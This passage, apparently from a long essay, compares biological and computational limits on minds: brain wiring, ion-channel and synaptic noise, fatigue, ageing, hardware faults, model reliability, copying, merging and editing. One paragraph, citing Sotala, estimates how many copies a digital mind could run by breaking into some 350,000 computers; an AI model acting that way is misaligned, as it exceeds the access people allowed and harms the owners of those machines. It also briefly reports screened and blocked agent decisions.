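Hofman also cited two estimates that use other methods. In 1984, John Prothero and John Sundsten considered the openings at the base of the cortex's folds, through which axons reach the white matter. As a brain grows, its folds become more numerous but narrower, and the total area of the openings peaks at a brain volume of about 2,800 cm³. In 1995, Peter Cochrane and colleagues modelled processing per second directly, using the number of connections and the speed of axons. The best-performing brain in their model was about twice the size of ours, and the human brain came within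 20 to 30% of its performance, so doubling the brain would improve its processing by only 25 to 43%. These estimates are close to Hofman's, but like his, they assume that a larger brain would keep the human design, and nobody can test them on a real primate.

### Fewer long-range links

Connecting every part of a brain directly to every other part becomes impractical as the number of parts grows. If each of *U* units sends a separate fibre to each of the others, the brain needs *U*(*U* − 1) fibres, which is 999,000 for a thousand units and nearly four million for two thousand. Hofman estimated that each module (a small column of neurons) in the human cortex connects to about a thousand others. A signal can then reach up to a million modules (1,000 × 1,000) in two steps, so most signals need to pass through only one module on the way.

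Ardesch and colleagues tested whether larger brains have sparser connections. They traced the main fibre bundles in living and preserved brains using a form of MRI that follows the movement of water along axons. They divided each hemisphere into 50 regions and counted how many pairs of regions were directly connected. The galago, a small primate with a 2.6 cm³ cerebrum, had 52% of the possible connections, while great apes, including humans, had 31 to 37%.

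Long connections in particular became rarer. The team counted a connection as long if it covered more than a fifth of the brain's length from front to back, which adjusts for brain size. Long connections made up 63% of the total in the galago, 59% in chimpanzees and 40% in humans. The corpus callosum also became smaller relative to the cortex. Each square centimetre of its cross-section served 90 square centimetres of cortex in the galago, 132 in chimpanzees and 211 in humans.

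This type of MRI misses some fibres and shows others that don't exist. The data also included only one brain for most of the monkey species. But the measurements of the corpus callosum don't depend on tracing fibres, and they show the same trend.

### Specialised areas and hemispheres

A brain needs fewer long connections if the neurons that communicate most are close together. Larger brains have more distinct cortical areas, each with dense connections inside it and relatively few to the rest of the brain. The neurobiologist Mark Changizi told Scientific American that these divisions are "backbends that the brain has to do" to keep its parts in contact, and aren't evidence of greater intelligence. Folding the cortex also shortens the distances. If a mouse's brain grew to human size without changing shape, its cortex would have an area of about 480 square centimetres, according to Hofman.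 The folded human cortex fits about 2,000 square centimetres into the same volume.

James Ringo and colleagues suggested in *Time is of the essence* (1994) that the same problem made the two hemispheres specialise. They calculated that an average insulated axon takes more than 25 milliseconds to carry a signal from one temporal lobe to the other. One crossing might not matter much, but a task that needs five in a row would be delayed by at least 125 milliseconds, a quarter of the half-second in which a person can name a picture. A brain can avoid the delay by keeping all the circuits for such a task in one hemisphere, as most people's brains do for much of language.

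Ringo's group predicted that elephants and whales would have strongly specialised hemispheres too. Ardesch and colleagues found that the wiring of the two hemispheres differed more in larger primate brains, which fits the idea. But because they measured wiring and not delay, a shortage of space for fibres could explain the result just as well. Ringo's group also used a simulated network to support the idea, but the network may have behaved as it did for another reason.

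The remaining long connections seem to matter a great deal. Scientific American describes a 2009 study in which Martijn van den Heuvel and colleagues found that people whose brain areas communicated through fewer intermediate areas had higher IQ scores. Edward Bullmore's group tested 29 people that year and found that those with faster and more direct communication between areas had better working memory. These are correlations, so we can't tell from them whether faster connections would make someone more intelligent.

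### Bostrom's latency calculation

In the passage on AI Impacts, Bostrom uses signal speed to compare how large a brain and a computer can be. He asks how big a system can get if a signal must travel between any two of its parts and back within 10 milliseconds. At 120 metres a second, a signal covers 0.6 metres in the 5 milliseconds available each way, so the system has to fit inside a sphere 0.6 metres across. That sphere has a volume (π*D*³/6, where *D* is the diameter) of about 0.11 cubic metres, or about 80 human brains.

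For an electronic system, he gives about 6 × 10¹⁷ cubic metres, the size of a dwarf planet. A sphere of that volume is about 1,050 kilometres across, so a signal would have to travel at about 2.1 × 10⁸ metres a second to cross it in 5 milliseconds. That speed is typical of light in a glass fibre, but the passage mentions the speed of light in a vacuum, 3 × 10⁸ metres a second. At the vacuum speed, the sphere could be 1,500 kilometres across and have nearly three times the volume.

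The figure for brains is too high because it assumes that every connection is as fast as the fastest axons. At 5 metres a second, a more typical speed, the sphere would be only 2.5 centimetres across. A human brain is about 14 centimetres across if we treat it as a sphere, so a signal at that speed takes 28 milliseconds to cross it and 56 to go there and back. The human brain therefore exceeds Bostrom's 10-millisecond limit for most of its connections, yet people think well enough. The limit shows how strongly size depends on signal speed, but a brain can exceed it and still work as one system.

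### Distance inside computers

Signals travel much faster in computers than in brains, but computers also perform their operations much faster, so distance still causes delays. Signals in cables and optical fibres travel at about 2 × 10⁸ metres a second. A 2 GHz processor completes a clock cycle every half nanosecond, and in that time a signal covers about 10 centimetres.

| Distance | Shortest one-way delay | Clock ticks at 2 GHz |
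|---|---|---|
| 10 cm, between neighbouring chips | 0.5 nanoseconds | 1 |
| 2 m, within a rack | 10 nanoseconds | 20 |
| 100 m, across a hall | 0.5 microseconds | 1,000 |
| 1 km, across a large site | 5 microseconds | 10,000 |
| 1,000 km, between cities | 5 milliseconds | 10 million |

Signals inside a chip are slower than these figures suggest. The wires are so thin that they have a high resistance, and each wire has to charge before its far end changes voltage. Doubling the length of a wire doubles both its resistance and the charge it needs, so the delay quadruples. Engineers break long wires into short sections with small amplifiers between them, which renew the signal much as an axon does at the gaps in its myelin. The delay then grows only in proportion to the length. A signal can still take several clock cycles to cross a large chip.

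Distance is often a small part of the delay. A processor typically takes about 100 nanoseconds to get data from its main memory. A signal could travel 20 metres in that time, but the memory is only a few centimetres away, so most of the delay comes from the circuits that find and send the data. In a data centre, the switches that direct traffic between machines add further delay.

Distance slows a computation more when its parts have to communicate more often. A 100-layer language model whose chips exchange results twice in each layer needs 200 consecutive exchanges for every token. Across a 100-metre hall, the travel time adds 0.1 milliseconds per token, which users wouldn't notice. Between cities 1,000 kilometres apart, it adds a full second, so the model could write no more than one token a second. Companies therefore keep the chips that serve one copy of a model close together, and send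 different users' requests to different sites. The brain similarly keeps most of its communication local.

A faster machine has to be smaller if signal delays are to stay the same relative to its speed. Bostrom's machine the size of a dwarf planet would suit a mind that works at the speed of a human brain. If a mind ran 10,000 times faster, as Yudkowsky and Soares imagine, a 10-millisecond round trip would have to shrink to one microsecond, and the machine would have to fit into a sphere 100 metres across. That still leaves room for a great many chips. At ten million times the speed of a brain, the sphere would be only 10 centimetres across, smaller than a human head.

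## Noise in neurons, fatigue and ageing

Thinner axons would let a brain fit in more connections and make them shorter. But the proteins that produce spikes sometimes open at random, and in a very thin axon this sets off false signals. Synapses are unreliable too. In the passage on AI Impacts, Bostrom argues that noisy neurons force the brain to use several elements to encode a single bit. He adds that microprocessors, unlike brains, don't tire after a few hours of work or start to decay after a few decades.

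### Why ion channels open at random

An ion channel is a single protein that opens by changing shape. The molecules around it are always moving, and it is so small that their collisions can flip it open or shut. Physicists measure the energy of this motion by *kT*, where *T* is the temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. If the open shape has energy *E* more than the closed one, a simple two-state channel is open for this fraction of the time:

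1 / (1 + e^(*E*/*kT*))

With an energy gap of 3*kT* between its open and shut states, a channel that should be shut is open 4.7% of the time. Raising this to 6*kT* reduces the error to 0.25% but doubles the energy a signal needs to overcome the gap. Simon Laughlin, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, compared the channel to a spring in an interview with Scientific American. A stiffer spring is switched less often by noise but takes more work to move.

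A channel also senses the voltage only roughly, because it responds to the few ions next to it and their number keeps changing. Betancourt and Machta (2026), in *Thermal fluctuations set fundamental limits on ion channel function*, calculated that a one-nanosecond reading would be wrong by 180 to 900 millivolts. The error shrinks with the square root of the length of the reading, so over 10 microseconds it is a hundred times smaller, at 2 to 9 millivolts. Real channels respond to changes of about 10 millivolts, and those in the fastest axons must do so in about 10 microseconds. Evolution therefore seems to have had little room to improve a sensor of this size, although Betancourt and Machta can't rule out a less noisy way of sensing the ions.

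Neurons reduce the noise by using many channels. If *N* channels each have probability *p* of being open, the current typically strays from its average by a fraction √((1 − *p*)/(*Np*)), according to *Channel noise in neurons* by White, Rubinstein and Kay. When *p* is 0.1, this fraction is 30% for 100 channels and 3% for 10,000. Doubling the precision takes four times as many channels. The cell then needs more pumps and more energy to run them, as *Homeostatic regulation of neuronal function* points out.

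### The minimum width of an axon

A single open channel lets about the same current into a thin axon as into a wide one. In a wide axon the charge spreads along the inside and hardly changes the voltage, but a thin axon has a much higher internal resistance, so the charge builds up near the channel. If the channel stays open long enough, the voltage there reaches the threshold and a spike travels down the axon, even though the neuron never fired.

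Recording from such thin fibres is difficult, so most of the evidence comes from simulations. Faisal and Laughlin (2002), in *Channel noise limits the minimum diameter of axons*, gave a model axon 60 sodium channels per square micrometre of membrane and let each channel open and close at random. At that density, a stretch one micrometre long has about 190 channels if the axon is one micrometre wide, but only 19 if it is 0.1 micrometres wide. Axons thinner than 0.1 micrometres produced more than five false spikes a second. Halving or doubling the channel density didn't change this result.

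Aldo Faisal, John White and Laughlin published a fuller model in 2005, in *Ion-channel noise places limits on the miniaturization of the brain's wiring*. They used newer data on single channels and simulated two very different axons, one from a rodent's cortex and one from a squid. According to BioNumbers' *Diameter of axon above which spontaneous action potentials begin to appear*, false spikes began to appear at widths between 0.15 and 0.3 micrometres, at a rate of more than one every 50 seconds. The critical width for the mammalian axon is given as 0.15 micrometres, and below it the rate rises exponentially as the axon narrows.

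Faisal and Laughlin (2007), in *Stochastic Simulations on the Reliability of Action Potential Propagation in Thin Axons*, used the same model to follow spikes along the fibre. The three studies together give these thresholds:

| Axon width (micrometres) | Behaviour in the models |
|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | Reliable |
| 0.15–0.3 | False spikes begin to appear |
| 0.2 (squid type) | About one false spike a second |
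| Below 0.1 | More than five false spikes a second |
| 0.08–0.1 | So many false spikes that communication breaks down |

Popular accounts sometimes put the limit higher. Scientific American quotes Laughlin as saying that axons become "impossibly noisy" at 0.15 to 0.2 micrometres. According to the papers, false spikes only begin to appear at about that width, and axons become useless at roughly half of it. The article's figure of six accidental spikes a second for the brain's smallest axons fits the papers better, since the thinnest known axons are about 0.1 micrometres wide.

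The match between the model's limit and the thinnest real axons is good evidence that noise has stopped evolution from making them any thinner. But O'Donnell and van Rossum, in *Spontaneous action potentials and neural coding in unmyelinated axons*, later found in simulations that the rate of spontaneous action potentials also depends on the axon's length. A real axon may also vary in width along its length. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Study May Reverse Century-Old Understanding of The Shape of ‘Arms’ on Mammals’* (2024) describes mouse axons shaped like pearls on a string.

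Most axons are also wider than the minimum. The fibres that link neighbouring neurons in the cortex average 0.3 micrometres in width, and nine times as many would fit into the same space at 0.1. Thicker axons carry spikes faster and with less variation in timing. In the simulated squid-type axon 0.2 micrometres wide, the timing of a spike varied by 0.38 milliseconds where it started and by about 0.6 milliseconds after it had travelled 2 millimetres. The information in each spike fell from 3.5 bits to 2.6. Fewer than 1% of spikes failed on the way, even in axons 0.1 micrometres wide.

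The same channel noise also makes cell bodies unusable below a diameter of about 3 micrometres. *The effect of cell size and channel density on neuronal information encoding* reports that model cells smaller than 2 micrometres fired spontaneously 30 times a second, and that they would have too little room for the mitochondria needed to power their spikes.

### Unreliable synapses

A spike that reaches a synapse often has no effect on the next cell. The synapse stores its neurotransmitter in packets called vesicles, and a spike doesn't always make it release one. In one well-studied type of hippocampal neuron, only about 20% of spikes trigger a release, according to *Synapse Geometry and Receptor Dynamics Modulate Synaptic Strength*.

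The brain compensates by connecting the same two neurons at several points. If each contact transmits with probability 0.3, independently of the others, a single contact fails 70% of the time. Five contacts all fail together 17% of the time (0.7⁵), and ten all fail together 2.8% of the time (0.7¹⁰).

Real connections are often less reliable. *Presynaptic stochasticity improves energy efficiency and helps alleviate the stability-plasticity dilemma* cites recordings in which connections released nothing after 30 to 40% of spikes, even with as many as ten release sites. If ten sites acted independently, each released a vesicle after only about 10% of spikes.

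Even when the signal gets through, its strength varies. If ten contacts each transmit with probability 0.3, three do so on average, but the standard deviation is about 1.4, so two to four is common. A neuron that adds up 1,000 such contacts receives about 300 releases, give or take 14, or about 5%. Averaging over many cells in this way gives the brain a fairly steady signal even though its individual parts are unreliable.

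Reducing noise takes extra tissue and energy. Ten contacts need about ten times as much membrane and machinery as one. *Energy-efficient population coding constrains network size of a neuronal array system* explains that noise may also require the brain to use more neurons for the same task. If the noise in each neuron is independent, halving the error takes four times as many neurons. Beyond some point, the extra precision isn't worth the tissue and energy. Schreiber, Machens and colleagues (2002) calculated the number of ion channels that would give a cell the most information for the energy it uses, and found that the best number depends partly on how reliable the cell's input is.

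### Savings and benefits from noise

A synapse that doesn't release its neurotransmitter also saves energy, and the saving may be worth more than the lost signal. A neuron receives thousands of inputs but sends out only a few bits, so it has to discard most of what it receives anyway. Levy and Baxter (2002), in *Energy-Efficient Neuronal Computation via Quantal Synaptic Failures*, worked out the failure rate that best matches the information coming in to the information going out:

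*f* ≈ 4^(−*H*)

Here *H* is the entropy of the neuron's output in each short time step. A neuron that fires in 5% of the steps has an entropy of 0.29 bits, so the best failure rate is about 67%, close to the 70% in the example above. If the neuron fires in only 1% of the steps, the best failure rate rises to 89%.

Some researchers have argued instead that reliable synapses use energy better. *Effects of Metabolic Energy on Synaptic Transmission and Dendritic Integration in Pyramidal* traces the disagreement to which cells each calculation includes. Reliable release looks efficient if only the sending cell is counted, but the receiving cell uses much more energy, and including it favours frequent failures. This is a strong argument that much of the unreliability saves energy, though it doesn't show that evolution found the best possible failure rate.

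Noise can also help a cell detect weak signals. Suppose a neuron needs a rise of 15 millivolts to fire and a signal supplies only 12. Without noise, the neuron never fires. Adding random fluctuations with a standard deviation of 3 millivolts pushes the total past the threshold about 16% of the time when the signal is present and almost never when it isn't. With much more noise, the cell would fire at random. Biologists call this effect stochastic resonance. In 2003, Attila Priplata and colleagues found that older people swayed less when they stood on insoles that vibrated at random, too faintly for them to feel.

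*Solving difficult problems creatively* suggests that noise in small neurons helps people find new ideas. This is speculation, but programmers do add randomness to software for a similar reason. The randomness can stop a search from getting stuck on the first fairly good answer, and programmers can also turn it off.

### Attention, sleep and mental fatigue

People become unreliable at dull tasks within minutes. In 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer moving in small steps around a blank dial and press a key whenever it made a double step. They missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that.

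Lack of sleep makes such lapses much more common. In 2003, Hans Van Dongen and colleagues limited volunteers to four, six or eight hours in bed a night for two weeks and tested how quickly they responded to a light. After two weeks of six-hour nights, people had about as many lapses as others who had gone a whole night without sleep. Four-hour nights caused as many lapses as two nights without sleep. The volunteers rated themselves only slightly sleepy, so they underestimated how much worse they had become.

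Short-term sleep loss impairs attention more than reasoning. In 2010, Julian Lim and David Dinges combined the results of 70 papers on the subject. Lapses in simple attention worsened by about 0.78 standard deviations, while accuracy in reasoning fell by only 0.13, which could have been due to chance. A tired person may therefore miss a warning light even when they can still solve a hard problem.

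The effect of an ordinary day's work is smaller. In 2016, Hans Henrik Sievertsen and colleagues analysed about two million school tests from Denmark. Scores fell by 0.9% of a standard deviation for each hour later in the day that the test was taken, or about a seventh of a point on an IQ scale. A break of 20 to 30 minutes raised scores by 1.7% of a standard deviation. But children take these tests for a limited time, and someone who has worked for ten hours without a break would probably do worse.

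Nobody knows exactly why thinking is tiring. A popular theory held that self-control uses up a limited mental resource, but a 2016 replication in 23 laboratories found almost no effect. In 2022, Antonius Wiehler and colleagues gave about 40 people hard or easy mental tasks for more than six hours. Those given the hard tasks became more likely to choose a small immediate reward over a larger, later one. They also had more glutamate, a neurotransmitter, in part of the prefrontal cortex. The team suggested that people feel tired because the brain has to stop this build-up, but the study was small.

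Sotala describes how an uploaded mind could avoid fatigue by saving a copy of itself while rested and later replacing the tired mind with that copy. Language models already work somewhat like this, because each new conversation starts from the same parameters. A machine that runs all 168 hours of the week works about four times as long as a person with a 40-hour week. That gain is useful, but much smaller than the differences in speed between people and machines on many tasks.

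### Ageing

Mental abilities peak at different ages. In 2015, Joshua Hartshorne and Laura Germine combined online tests of tens of thousands of people with older results. Speed on simple tasks peaked at about 18 or 19, and some kinds of short-term memory peaked in the twenties or thirties. Vocabulary kept improving into the sixties or later. Older people therefore think more slowly but often know more, which helps explain why many professionals do their best work long after their reactions have slowed.

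Comparing people of different ages can mislead, because older generations had less schooling. In a 2012 study, Archana Singh-Manoux and colleagues avoided this problem by testing the same British civil servants over ten years. Reasoning scores fell by 3.6% in men who were 45 to 49 at the start and by 9.6% in men who were 65 to 70.

The loss of neurons explains only part of this decline. In 1997, Bente Pakkenberg and Hans Jørgen Gundersen estimated that people have about 10% fewer neurons in the neocortex at 90 than at 20. In 2003, Lisbeth Marner and colleagues found that the total length of insulated axons in the white matter falls much more, by about 45% between the ages of 20 and 80. This loss could make communication between distant brain areas slower and less reliable.

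Neurons may be able to last much longer than people do. Lorenzo Magrassi and colleagues transplanted developing mouse neurons into the brains of rats, which live longer, and reported in 2013 that the cells survived for up to 36 months, about twice the average life of the mice. The rest of the body seems to set much of the limit on how long neurons survive, so medicine might extend it. However, the transplants didn't show that an old brain can keep thinking as well as a young one.

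### Errors in computer hardware

A transistor in a modern chip uses thousands of times the energy *kT* to switch, so heat alone almost never flips it. Chips still make errors because of manufacturing faults, wear and particles from cosmic rays. In a 2009 paper, Bianca Schroeder and colleagues reported on two and a half years of memory errors in Google's data centres. Each year, more than 8% of memory modules had at least one correctable error, and about 1.3% of machines had an uncorrectable one.

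Computer memory corrects errors with less redundancy than the brain's ten contacts. A parity bit records whether a group of bits has an odd or even number of ones, so it no longer matches if one of them flips. When several groups overlap, the pattern of mismatches identifies the faulty bit, and the memory flips it back. Servers commonly add 8 check bits to every 64 bits of data, which takes 12.5% more storage and lets them correct any single-bit error in the group and detect any two.

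Errors in the processor are harder to catch. In 2021, Harish Dixit and colleagues at Facebook described a faulty processor that calculated the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³ as 0 instead of 156. It gave no warning, and the mistake caused files to go missing. That same year, Peter Hochschild and colleagues at Google reported finding a few faulty processor cores per several thousand machines. Operators now look for faulty cores by running test calculations with known answers.

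Microprocessors do decay, contrary to what Bostrom suggested. When Meta trained its Llama 3 language model on 16,384 AI chips, training stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Faults in the chips or their attached memory caused at least 220 of these interruptions. At that rate, such faults would affect about 9% of the chips in a year, nearly the share of neurons that a neocortex loses in 70 years. But engineers can replace a chip and restart the program from a saved copy, which nobody can do for a brain.

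### Reliable parts and reliable thought

A language model can make mistakes even when every chip works perfectly, because it may have learned something false, misinterpreted the question or chosen a bad plan. Human errors also have causes other than noise. Some neuroscientists argue that, in complex tasks, most of the variation in people's behaviour comes from the brain's rough approximations rather than from noise in its neurons.

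METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures how reliably models complete tasks of different lengths, where length is the time a skilled person needs. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR put this horizon at 16 hours or more for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The model's 80% horizon was only about 3 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long, so the gap between the two horizons could be wider.

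Random mistakes don't fully explain this gap. If the model had the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of work, and a 50% horizon of 16 hours, its 80% horizon would be 16 × log 0.8 / log 0.5, or 5.2 hours. The measured figure is lower, so the model must be failing some fairly short tasks for reasons other than their length.

The horizon shrinks quickly as the required reliability rises. METR's method assumes that the odds of success change by a fixed factor each time the task length doubles. The odds are 1 to 1 at 16 hours and 4 to 1 at 3 hours. Extending the same curve to odds of 99 to 1 gives a task length of about 4 minutes. That is far beyond what the tests can measure precisely, but a company that needs 99% reliability can't rely on the 16-hour figure.

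Repeating the work can help, as extra contacts help a synapse. In 2022, Xuezhi Wang and colleagues had a Google language model answer a set of school mathematics problems 40 times each and took the most common answer to each problem. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 74.4%. The method works when the mistakes differ between attempts. If the model has learned the wrong rule, most of its attempts will give the same wrong answer, just as ten contacts will all receive a false spike from their shared axon.

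An outside check is more powerful than a vote. If a model succeeds half the time and a test catches every failure, seven independent attempts produce at least one success 99.2% of the time (1 − 0.5⁷). Computer programs and formal proofs often allow such checks. A mistake in a medical diagnosis or a business plan may not become clear until someone has acted on it.

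## Fixed structure, slow learning and minds that cannot be copied

Engineers can save a copy of a program, try a change and undo it if it fails, but nobody can do this with a brain. Most of the software advantages on Bostrom's list depend on this difference. People change as they learn, but slowly, and within a structure that mostly forms before adulthood.

### What can change in an adult brain

A synapse can become stronger within minutes. At many synapses in the hippocampus and cortex, one type of receptor opens fully only if neurotransmitter arrives while the receiving cell is already active. Calcium then enters the cell and makes it add more ordinary receptors, so the next spike has a larger effect. The extra strength fades within hours unless the cell makes new proteins to stabilise it.

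The brain's large-scale layout changes much less. Nearly all cortical neurons form before birth, and the main bundles of long-range axons are in place by early childhood. In the passage on AI Impacts, Bostrom says much of this architecture is fixed from birth or slow to change, while synaptic details can change over days.

Some circuits settle during a critical period, when experience affects them far more than it does later. In 1970, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel closed one eye of kittens at different ages and recorded from cells in the visual cortex. In the fourth and fifth weeks of life, six days of closure cut the number of cells that responded to that eye to a fraction of normal. By the end of the third month, closure no longer had this effect, and closing an adult cat's eye for more than a year had no detectable effect. The two eyes compete for the same cortical neurons, and an eye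 that sends no useful signals loses its connections.

The adult brain's stability is partly chemical. In 2002, Tommaso Pizzorusso and colleagues used an enzyme to dissolve the nets of sugar and protein that surround many neurons in the visual cortex of adult rats. Closing one eye then shifted the cells' responses toward the open eye, as it does in young animals. Adult neurons can therefore be more flexible than they normally are, but an animal whose circuits all stayed that flexible might lose what it learned when young.

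Human hearing has a similar early period. Xie and Alanwar report that infants at six months can distinguish some foreign speech sounds that they can no longer tell apart at twelve months.

Adults can still learn a great deal. In 2011, Katherine Woollett and Eleanor Maguire reported on 79 trainee taxi drivers in London, who had to memorise about 25,000 streets over three or four years. The 39 who qualified had gained grey matter in the back of the hippocampus, while trainees who failed and people who never trained had not. Those who qualified had practised for about 35 hours a week, or more than 5,000 hours over three years. They had also become worse than the untrained group at redrawing a complicated figure from memory, possibly because of what they had learned. The scans couldn't show what had changed inside the tissue.

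### Language, schooling and the division of labour

People get around part of this limit by using what others have learned. Xie and Alanwar compare a word to an entry number in a codebook that speaker and listener share. The word "car" is short because the listener already knows what a car is. But people's codebooks differ. One study they cite found between 5 and 13 distinct meanings of common nouns such as "penguin" among 100 people, each of whom assumed that everyone else meant the same thing.

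Learning the codebook takes years. A 20-year-old native speaker of American English knows about 42,000 dictionary words. Thirteen years of school, at roughly 1,000 hours a year, total 13,000 hours. Writing preserves knowledge for centuries, but each reader must still read it at about 238 words a minute, so a 100,000-word book takes seven hours. Fifty such books take 350 hours, not counting any practice.

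Deaf children at a newly expanded school in Nicaragua turned the gestures they used at home into a structured language, Nicaraguan Sign Language, within two cohorts. The group depended on its younger members for this, since the innovations came from signers who had joined before about the age of ten.

The division of labour saves people from learning everything. A patient benefits from a surgeon's training without repeating it. But as knowledge grows, specialists need longer to learn enough to advance their fields. The economist Benjamin Jones found in 2010 that the average age at which people made great inventions or Nobel-winning discoveries rose by about six years over the twentieth century.

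Sotala cites James Bach's argument that organisations, which combine the work of many specialists, are already intelligent agents more powerful than any individual. On this view, AI would make organisations stronger but not fundamentally different. Sotala replies that organisations can add people but can't speed up a single line of thought or design new mental modules. They also lose efficiency as they grow, and small interest groups can take over their goals. His reply is convincing on speed, but an organisation that uses AI could gain some of the other abilities.

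### Copying

A trained language model is a file of numbers. A connection that carries 50 gigabytes a second can copy a model with a trillion one-byte parameters in 20 seconds, and the copy has every skill of the original. A person takes nine months to gestate and two or three decades to become productive, and Sotala cites a cost of $216,000 to $252,000 for raising an American child to 18.

Copies still need hardware to run on. Sotala estimated how many a digital mind could make if it broke into as many computers as the largest criminal networks of his day, about 350,000. A volunteer computing project with 290,000 machines was then reaching 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. If each machine became a hundred times faster and a mind needed 10¹³ FLOP/s, the stolen machines could run about

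(350,000 / 290,000) × 10¹⁵ × 100 / 10¹³ ≈ 12,000 copies.

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue that the number of digital minds could grow exponentially as long as their work paid for new hardware. An owner could also delete an old mind and immediately run the newest edition in its place.

Companies now run copies on this scale. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that about 30,000 AI agents had been doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. An agent is a language model that uses software tools and takes many steps without waiting for a person. None of the measured work was fully autonomous. Anthropic screened more than a billion of the agents' decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000, but even rare mistakes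 become frequent across so many copies, and the total blocked was over 21,000.

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how the creator of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, used Anthropic's model Claude to translate 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust. He estimated that a small team would have needed a year. He used about 50 automated workflows over 11 days, with up to 64 instances of Claude writing at once. The writing took about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, and fixing some 1,600 compilation errors took about 12 more hours.

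The copies did not co-operate automatically. About two minutes into the full run, one instance set aside unfinished work in the shared files, another restored it and another deleted it, so Sumner had to forbid the commands they had used. A separate copy of the project for each instance would have filled the disk, so each group of 16 shared one. Two further instances reviewed each change without seeing the writer's reasoning, because an instance tends to favour its own code.

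The result works well enough for everyday use. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files inside Anthropic's own programming tool, evidence that the new version was running on millions of devices. But Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and the job suited copies unusually well. The old code specified what the new code had to do, and a test suite with a million checks could detect mistakes. Work without such checks would gain less from copies, and some knowledge takes time to acquire however many copies work on it. Anthropic's example is the effect of a drug over decades of use, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

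### Sharing memories

Bostrom imagined a billion copies of an AI program combining their databases every hour, so that each would know what the others had just learned. According to Sotala, Bostrom had already suggested in 2004 that a population of minds could keep nearly all its skills in a few shared modules.

Developers already pool learning in this way during training. Many chips hold the same parameters, and each group of chips processes different text and works out how the parameters should change. If *g*₁ to *g*ₙ are the changes that *n* groups calculate, every copy applies the average:

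*θ*′ = *θ* − *η*(*g*₁ + … + *g*ₙ)/*n*

Here *θ* stands for the old parameters, *θ*′ for the new ones and *η* for the step size. Every copy therefore learns from all the text.

Copies that have learned separately are harder to combine. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods that subtract the original parameters from those of each specialised copy and add the differences together. This can produce one model with several skills. But one skill may require raising a parameter that another requires lowering. Some methods therefore discard small changes and keep the direction that the larger ones share.

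Merging works because the copies start from the same parameters, so each parameter still plays roughly the same role in all of them. Brains have no common starting point. Two people store the same fact in different synapses, and no synapse in one brain has an exact counterpart in the other. For this reason, Bostrom warned that the earliest whole brain emulations could not simply swap memories. They would need a standard format for thoughts, which nobody has designed. Without one, two emulated people would have to talk, though possibly very fast.

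AI agents also share a lot through ordinary text and code. Voyager, an agent that played Minecraft, wrote a short program for each task it mastered and stored it in a library. Another agent can load such a library at once. But Hou and colleagues point out that skills collected in one setting often transfer badly to another.

### New modules

People recognise a friend's face without effort but have to work through a geometry problem. Bostrom attributes this to specialised circuits that handle vision automatically. An artificial mind with similar support for engineering or business strategy might find those subjects as easy as people find seeing.

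Sotala's most developed example is a "codic cortex", which Yudkowsky proposed in 2007 for perceiving program code. The visual system recognises a blue object as blue in both yellow and red light, although the light that reaches the eye differs. Similarly, a codic cortex would perceive two programs that compute the same thing as the same, even if their code looks quite different. For example, each number in the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and so on) is the sum of the two before it. One program might find the tenth number by calling itself to find the eighth and ninth, while another might start from the beginning and keep a record of the last two numbers.

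Such a module could not work perfectly, because no general method can decide for every pair of programs whether they do the same thing. It could still recognise many common cases. Current language models recognise many of them without a separately designed module, because they learned about code through the same kind of training as English. Their success weakens the case that each new field needs its own hand-built circuits.

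People can also adapt old circuits to new uses. Learning to read reorganises the visual cortex, according to Xie and Alanwar, though it takes a child years of practice.

A new module also has to work with the rest of the mind. Xie and Alanwar tested a robot controller that received camera images and written instructions. It completed the instructed task in 97% of trials when only the instruction identified the task, but in none when the layout of the scene also identified it, because the controller had learned to ignore the instruction.

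### Editing

Bostrom suggests that researchers could add neurons to one cortical area of a whole brain emulation, or make the neurons there more excitable, and see what happened. Sotala imagines trying changes on thousands or even millions of copies, testing each over a long period and deleting those that got worse. He also notes that performance on one production-planning problem improved by a factor of 43 million between 1988 and 2003, with a factor of about 1,000 coming from faster hardware and about 43,000 from better algorithms.

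Sotala's main reservation is that a mind may be hard to understand even when every part of it can be inspected. Language models support this concern. Engineers can read and overwrite any parameter, but a single fact usually depends on many parameters, and each parameter affects many facts.

A very small model shows the difficulty. Suppose it multiplies its first input by *a* and its second by *b*, then adds the results. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 1, it correctly answers 2 for the inputs (1, 1). Its engineers want it to answer 3 for the inputs (1, 0). Training on the new example alone raises *a* to 3 and leaves *b* at 1, because *b* has no effect on that example. The model then answers 4 for (1, 1), which it previously got right. Raising *a* to 3 and lowering *b* to −1 would have given both correct answers.

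Researchers have developed ways to change single facts in a language model without retraining it. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) describes an edit as a question paired with the answer the model should now give. Some methods make only changes that cancel out on old inputs, such as raising one parameter and lowering another by the same amount. In *LOKI*, Eskandar, Sirera Perelló and colleagues (2026) use the structure of the model's own parameters to find such changes, so they don't need the old data. They also choose different layers for different facts, and report up to 14% better average accuracy than earlier methods.

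Making a long series of edits to a model remains difficult. *EvoEdit* (2025) reports that two established methods lost much of the effect of earlier edits over ten rounds of 50 edits. In *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026), a new method outperformed its rivals on an eight-billion-parameter model up to 20 edits, but its overall score fell from 67.3% at 20 edits to 59.2% at 40. *HiEdit* (2026) shows that a model edited with another method could still answer correctly after 20,000 edits, when older methods often failed or produced nonsense, though the evidence is a set of selected examples.

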